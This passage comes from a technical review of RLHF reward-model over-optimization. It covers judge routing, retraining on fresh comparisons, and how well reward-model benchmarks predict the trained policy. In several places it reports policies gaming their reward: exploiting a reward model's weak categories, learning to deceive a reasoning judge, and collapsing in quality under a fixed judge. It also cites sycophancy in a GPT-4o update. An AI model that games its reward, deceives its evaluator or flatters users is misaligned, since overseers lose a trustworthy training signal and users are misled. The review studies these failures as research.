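| 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing which pairs to send to the judge by uncertainty works better than choosing them at random, so the uncertainty estimate identifies pairs that the reward model is likely to get wrong. But the judge takes longer on uncertain pairs. Judging 44.1% of the pairs took 3,007 seconds with uncertainty-based selection and 2,615 seconds with random selection. With equal judging time, the advantage would be about 2 percentage points instead of 4.8.

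The effect on a trained policy was small. Without the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy won 28.1% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. Sending the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs to the judge raised this to 29.8%, and sending a similar number of random pairs raised it to 28.5%. Differences this small could be due to chance. The researchers didn't plot quality against KL divergence, so their results don't show whether routing pairs to the judge postpones the decline in quality or only improves the reward signal before it.

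Routing can't correct errors that the reward model makes with confidence. If its training data favored long answers, a pair of ordinary answers that differ in length will resemble that data and won't be sent to the judge. The judge's verdicts also don't show how much better the winning answer is. To treat each verdict as 99% certain, the reward model must score the winner 4.6 points higher, whether the answer is slightly better or far better. A policy can also learn to deceive the stronger model used as the judge, as Liu and colleagues found with judges that reason.

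### Retraining on fresh comparisons

The remedies so far keep the reward model's training data fixed while the policy moves away from them. A developer can instead stop from time to time, collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If $k$ rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gain is

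$$
d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)
$$

In the earlier example, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, one round peaks at a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in two rounds would give a gain of 3.0, and in four rounds 4.3. Each new reward model starts near the policy it scores, so the policy never gets far enough away to exploit it badly.

These numbers are certainly too optimistic for many rounds, because the formula has no upper limit as $k$ grows. The formula also relies on the reinforcement learning curve at short distances, where that curve is known to be wrong. Gao and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, but they didn't run the experiment. This assumption is doubtful because a better policy's responses are closer in quality, and comparisons of them give a reward model less information.

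Razin and colleagues' reward models ranked a policy's responses more accurately when trained on data from that policy, which is indirect evidence that fresh comparisons help.

In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, quality by the gold standard fell under a fixed judge, even though the policies wrote new pairs of responses for it to compare at every training step. When the reasoning judge and the policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and dropped to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the best version would beat the final one in about 85% of comparisons. Across eight combinations of judge and policy size, the average loss after the peak was 130 points with reasoning judges and 60 with judges that gave only a verdict.

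A policy could also lose much of its variety while still getting a high rating. When the rating peaked in one run with a judge that gave only verdicts, 94% of the policy's stories began with the same line. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, so it may have been unreliable on such unusual text, and quality may have fallen by more or less than its ratings did.

Retraining the reward model on new human labels removes errors that arise because the model is out of date, but not labelers' biases, which return with each new batch of labels. One such bias, a preference for agreeable answers, probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

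Splitting comparisons among several rounds may reduce each reward model's accuracy less than it seems. Suppose a developer divides 300,000 comparisons among five rounds and trains each reward model on only 60,000. If the formula from *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* holds for trained policies, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, would be 3.32 in each round instead of 3.55. Labels that match the current policy would then be worth the small loss of accuracy.

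## Do reward-model benchmarks predict the trained policy?

A developer could compare reward models by training a policy with each one and seeing which policy is best. Having each model score a fixed set of benchmark responses takes far less time and computing power, so developers usually choose by benchmark accuracy. Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well. For reinforcement learning, they help rule out bad reward models but are a poor guide to which of several good ones will produce the best policy.

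### How the benchmarks work

*RewardBench* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, was the first benchmark for reward models. Each of its roughly 3,000 items has a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and a reward model gets a point if it scores the better response higher. The items cover ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Some of the worse responses have subtle but checkable faults, such as a bug in a program or an incorrect fact.

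Malik and colleagues made the successor, RewardBench 2, harder by showing the reward model four responses to each prompt. In five of the six domains, only one response is right and it must get the highest score, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users. Many older tests reuse prompts from the benchmarks that developers later use to test their policies, and this overlap can make a test look more predictive than it is.

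| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong responses | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors | 87.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | They reach a wrong answer | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should refuse | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | 98.4% |
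| Ties | 102 | They are wrong answers to a question with many right ones | 90.6% |

Instruction following is by far the hardest domain. It is also the only one where all four responses to a prompt always come from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar.

The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters has the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, at 84.1%. LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge, scored 82.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 76.5%. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a version of RewardBench 2 with only two responses per prompt. GPT-5's chat version scored 93.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 93.1% when it reasoned before answering and 91.6% when it didn't.

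The two sets of figures aren't comparable. A judge that orders 93% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four responses only 80% of the time ($0.93^3$) if its errors were independent. Errors tend to cluster on hard prompts, so the real figure would probably be higher.

### Experiments with simulated gold rewards

In 2024, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested whether accuracy on RewardBench predicts the result of optimization. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct and reversed a different share of the training labels for each. Then they treated each model in turn as the gold reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they measured how much of the possible improvement the proxy delivered:

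$$
\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J(\pi_0)}
$$

Here $J$ is a policy's average gold reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies are optimized against the proxy and the gold reward. If optimizing the gold reward directly raises $J$ by 2 points and optimizing the proxy raises it by 1.2, the proxy gives 60% of the possible improvement.

The rank correlation between proxy accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N with 1,280 samples and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. More accurate proxies usually produced higher shares, but proxies of similar accuracy often produced very different shares.

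Wen and colleagues also checked how well a developer would do by always picking the most accurate proxy. They ranked the resulting policies and averaged the reciprocal of the chosen policy's rank, so a choice that was always best would score 1 and a choice that always came second would score 0.5. The score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with about 0.31 for picking at random from nine proxies.

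To see what accuracy should predict in the simplest case, they assumed that the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Optimization then raises the gold reward by a fixed fraction of each point gained in the proxy score. Wen and colleagues calculated this fraction numerically, but it also has a simple form. If $a$ is the proxy's accuracy on random pairs, the fraction is

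$$
\sin^2\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big)
$$

where $\pi$ is the number 3.14, not a policy. An accuracy of 60% gives a fraction of 0.10, 75% gives 0.50, and 90% gives 0.90. Under these assumptions accuracy would tell a developer everything about the outcome.

The experiments didn't follow this curve closely. With one model as the gold reward, the gold score hardly fell as optimization increased, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy. Some of the accuracies were similar despite this difference, so accuracy alone can miss over-optimization.

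### Which test pairs predict best

Wen and colleagues also varied the quality of the responses in the test pairs, as measured by the gold reward. Accuracy was most predictive for best-of-N when the better response in each pair was middling and the worse one was poor. For PPO, it was most predictive when the better response was among the best and the worse one was middling. They explain that PPO moved the policy further, so its responses came from higher in the quality range. This fits the other evidence that errors among top-scoring responses do the most harm.

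The correlation also depended on which prompts were used to measure accuracy. For best-of-N, accuracy on math prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with improvement on math prompts, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on math prompts hardly predicted improvement in math (0.15). Wen and colleagues suggest that during training, learning from one kind of prompt also changes how the policy answers others.

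Wen and colleagues found less benefit in testing on the policy's own responses. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with these responses, compared with 0.61 for RewardBench's original responses and 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models. For best-of-N, it was lower with the policy's own responses (0.64) than with the original ones (0.75). They conclude that sampling from the policy may not be necessary. But their reward models shared a base model and differed only in random label errors, so none had a particular weakness on the policy's text that such a test could have revealed.

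Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67. With the number of human comparisons fixed, the extra responses gave no clear advantage for PPO.

Calibration error barely predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs where its scores imply 80% confidence. In *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026), well-calibrated reward models also tended to score higher on RewardBench 2, though not always. Calibration may therefore add little to a prediction based on accuracy.

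Adding a KL penalty to PPO seemed to make accuracy more predictive. The correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05. Part of that rise may be noise, because the correlation in the main experiment was 0.61 for the same reward models without a penalty. The 90 combinations also come from only ten models, so every correlation in the study is less certain than it would be with 90 independent combinations.

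### Whether moderately accurate reward models are better

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

The researchers trained three T5 language models, with about 60, 220 and 770 million parameters, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, with accuracies from 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. They then trained policies with PPO on these saved reward models and stopped a run if the policy moved too far from its starting point. Three other reward models scored the results.

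Those judges were 70%, 78% and 71% accurate, hardly better than the best reward models tested, so small differences between policies may be judging errors. The method of comparison also makes the paradox likely to appear by chance. If 20 reward models were equally useful, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only one time in 20, and a less accurate one would do so the other 19 times. Chen and colleagues show their results as surface plots without repeated runs, so readers can't tell how much of the advantage is due to chance.

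They attribute the result to overfitting. They also compared the rewards that the best-performing and the most accurate reward models gave during training. The best-performing model's rewards varied more for relevance and completeness but less for factuality, so reward variance doesn't explain all three results.

The researchers note that they used one dataset, small policies and a single type of reward model. Their study is a reason to doubt that a few extra points of accuracy always help, but not a reason to prefer a less accurate reward model.

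### Testing the prediction with human votes

Simulated experiments leave open whether people would notice the difference. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training policies with nine public reward models and having people vote on the results. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts: 16,038 human choices between answers from 20 language models, and 2,555 problems with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single model.

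The training worked as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts.
2. Each reward model scored all of them. Its top response became the preferred one, and a response from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one.
3. The researchers trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization.
4. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days, including votes on three untrained models for comparison.

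The best policy got a rating of 1,216 and the worst 1,172, with a margin of error of about 10 points each. On this scale, the best would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement over the original Llama model, which got 1,178. One of them was Nemotron-340B, the largest reward model in the test.

| Measure of the reward model | Relation to the policy's rating |
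|---|---|
| Accuracy on individual human choices | The best predictor |
| Accuracy in the reward model's weakest category | Even better, with a correlation of 0.80 |
| Accuracy on checkable problems | Positive but weaker, and best for math |
| Agreement with people on how the 20 language models rank overall | Almost none |
| Score on the first RewardBench | Negative |

Ranking whole language models is too easy a test. Each of the 20 models appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so a reward model can misjudge many single answers and still get the averages in the right order, but training uses its scores for single answers. Frick and colleagues suggest that the weakest category matters because a policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which the reward model is unreliable.

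The researchers chose reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the differences in score were small and may have reflected how closely developers had tuned their models to that benchmark. The negative correlation with RewardBench therefore doesn't mean that a high score there makes the trained policy worse.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their own benchmark and the votes. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.22 to 0.95. They also compared a dozen measures across a dozen domains, so the best result is likely to look good partly by luck. The result also depends heavily on the Athene family of reward models, which the two highest-rated policies both used. The team behind Athene included several of the benchmark's authors.

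Frick and colleagues also warn that methods such as PPO, which sample new responses during training, may place different demands on a reward model than direct preference optimization does.

### High benchmark scores that fail in PPO

Malik and colleagues tested both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven benchmarks covering math, code, facts and instructions, using the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best response. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the selected responses was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive RewardBench 2 domain, and the math domain was especially predictive of results in math and code.

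For the PPO test, they used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model and measured its average score on nine benchmarks. The starting score was 54.1. The 17 reward models fall into four groups:

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on prompts like those used for PPO | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
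| Built on Tulu, trained only on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models scored highest on the benchmark and in best-of-16, yet they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points. One of the nine reward models in the first row scored 49.8 on the benchmark but trained a policy as good as those from reward models that scored nearly 20 points higher.

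In the published scores, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the PPO result also depends heavily on which reward models are included. It is 0.72 across all 17 models but −0.72 without the three trained on reversed preferences. Among the remaining 14, models that scored higher on RewardBench 2 tended to do worse in PPO, although the benchmark's correlation with best-of-16 is still positive, at 0.66. The 14-model result is more relevant to developers, who wouldn't seriously consider a model trained on reversed preferences.

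Checking the other benchmarks would not have given a better warning. RM-Bench, Preference Proxy Evaluations and the first RewardBench also ranked the three Llama-based models at or near the top. Across the 17 reward models, the benchmarks' scores correlate with each other at 0.89 to 0.98, so averaging several of them adds little information.

Lineage here includes fine-tuning as well as the original pretrained model. Tulu and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their fine-tuning. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty.

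They don't establish its cause, but another of their experiments suggests one. On 977 prompts, reward models slightly favored responses from their own base model or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore push a Tulu policy toward Llama's habits, whether or not these improve the answers. In best-of-16, all candidates come from Tulu, so such a preference has less effect on which one is chosen.

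The evidence covers only one starting policy and five mismatched reward models, all of which use the policy's tokenizer. Malik and colleagues recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model and prompts instead of downloading the reward model itself.

### Equal scores, opposite results

Two reward models can also score almost the same on several benchmarks but have opposite effects on the policies trained with them. Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on the pairwise version of RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on human choices from Preference Proxy Evaluations. They used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and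 instruction following, but the other policy's performance collapsed.

The reward models' written reasons differed more than their verdicts. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each model's reasons with a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, when the verdict was correct, RRM-32B's reasons failed this check 59.0% of the time and Qwen3-14B's failed 40.0% of the time. In one illustration, someone's presentation has gone badly and a judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained by that judge would learn to use bullet points.

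The comparison involves only two reward models, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, which may also have contributed to the result. Still, any benchmark can easily add a check of generative reward models' reasons, and this check distinguished the two models when accuracy didn't.

### Predicting results for personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests cases where the better answer depends on who is asking. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a record of what the user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that meets those wishes and one that avoids meeting them. The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, also by Gemini 3 Flash.

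In the main test, the reward models aren't given the user's history, so their scores can't reflect that user's particular preferences. They do better than chance partly because most people share many of these preferences. Human raters also gave the preferred responses higher marks for general helpfulness, 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6, so a reward model can get some pairs right without information about the user. Accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues added the user's history directly to the prompt, but recovered when a separate model first turned the history into a list of likely preferences.

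The researchers tested whether the benchmark predicts results by using six scalar reward models with a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. A larger Qwen model judged how well the answers matched each user's wishes. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these judgments was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two earlier personalized benchmarks, the correlations were at most 0.09 and 0.14.

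With six reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be clearly different from zero. Swapping two neighbors in one of the rankings could be enough to remove the new benchmark's lead in best-of-16. Ma and colleagues calculate narrow confidence intervals, but these reflect how precisely they measured each reward model's accuracy, not the uncertainty from having only six models. The new benchmark did clearly better than the earlier ones on a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, at about 0.92 compared with 0.66 to 0.70, but this result is based on the same six models.

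### Why best-of-N is easier to predict

Accuracy and best-of-N both depend only on the order of the scores. A reward model that usually puts the better response first on a benchmark will usually do so among N candidates if they resemble the benchmark's responses. The candidates also come from a fixed policy, so the reward model's earlier scores don't influence them. Direct preference optimization on a fixed set of responses is similar, which may be why accuracy predicted the human votes in Frick and colleagues' experiment.

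Reinforcement learning also depends on factors that a fixed benchmark doesn't measure. The spread of the reward model's scores affects how fast the policy learns, which is why the policy learned slowly from Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. The training prompts may differ from the benchmark's, as they did for the reward models in Malik and colleagues' third group. And the policy changes during training, so it may eventually produce responses unlike any in the benchmark.

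A KL penalty can also hide differences between reward models. If it stops every policy before the reward models' errors do much harm, a better reward model will produce only a slightly better policy. This could explain why nine reward models with very different benchmark scores produced nearly the same policy, although Malik and colleagues didn't test the explanation.

The correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N performance applies to a policy that still makes many plain mistakes. Malik and colleagues first tried sampling responses from stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice between them mattered little. They settled on a weaker model whose responses varied more in quality. The benchmark may be less predictive for a policy whose answers are mostly good.

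### What a useful evaluation measures

The most informative test uses the same prompts and policy as the reward model's intended training run. For each prompt, the developer samples several responses from the policy and has people or a reliable checker compare them. This test is harder for reward models than the usual benchmark. Frick and colleagues tested reward models on problems with checkable answers, where both responses in a pair came from the same language model. The best scalar reward model chose the correct response only 69% of the time on average, and most of the others did so between 56% and 64% of the time.

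If two reward models have accuracies of about 70%, a 3-point difference between them exceeds the margin of error only when each is tested on at least about 1,800 pairs. Fewer are enough if both models score the same pairs.

A single accuracy figure would still hide the most important errors, so the developer should report several results separately:

- **Close pairs:** accuracy on pairs that labelers call only slightly different.
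- **Top responses:** accuracy among the responses that the reward model itself scores highest. The harm-aware accuracy of Shang and colleagues goes part of the way.
- **Ties:** the typical score gap between responses that people judge equally good, compared with the gap between better and worse ones.
- **Spread:** the variance of the scores for each prompt, which requires no labels.
- **Weakest category:** accuracy on the kind of prompt that the reward model handles worst.

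These results can rule out some reward models, but no study has shown that any combination of them reliably identifies the best one. The last step is a short training run with each remaining candidate, using the same starting policy, prompts, algorithm and KL penalty as the planned run. A judge that wasn't trained on the same preference data should compare the resulting policies, and the developer should also check their responses for length, confidence and sycophancy.

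Short runs favor reward models with widely spread scores, because the policy learns quickly from them at first. Short runs may also end before over-optimization begins, so it is worth continuing with the one or two best candidates until quality stops rising. Repeating runs with different random seeds matters too. The nine well-matched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment produced policies within 1.2 points of each other, and a single run can't show whether a gap that small is real.
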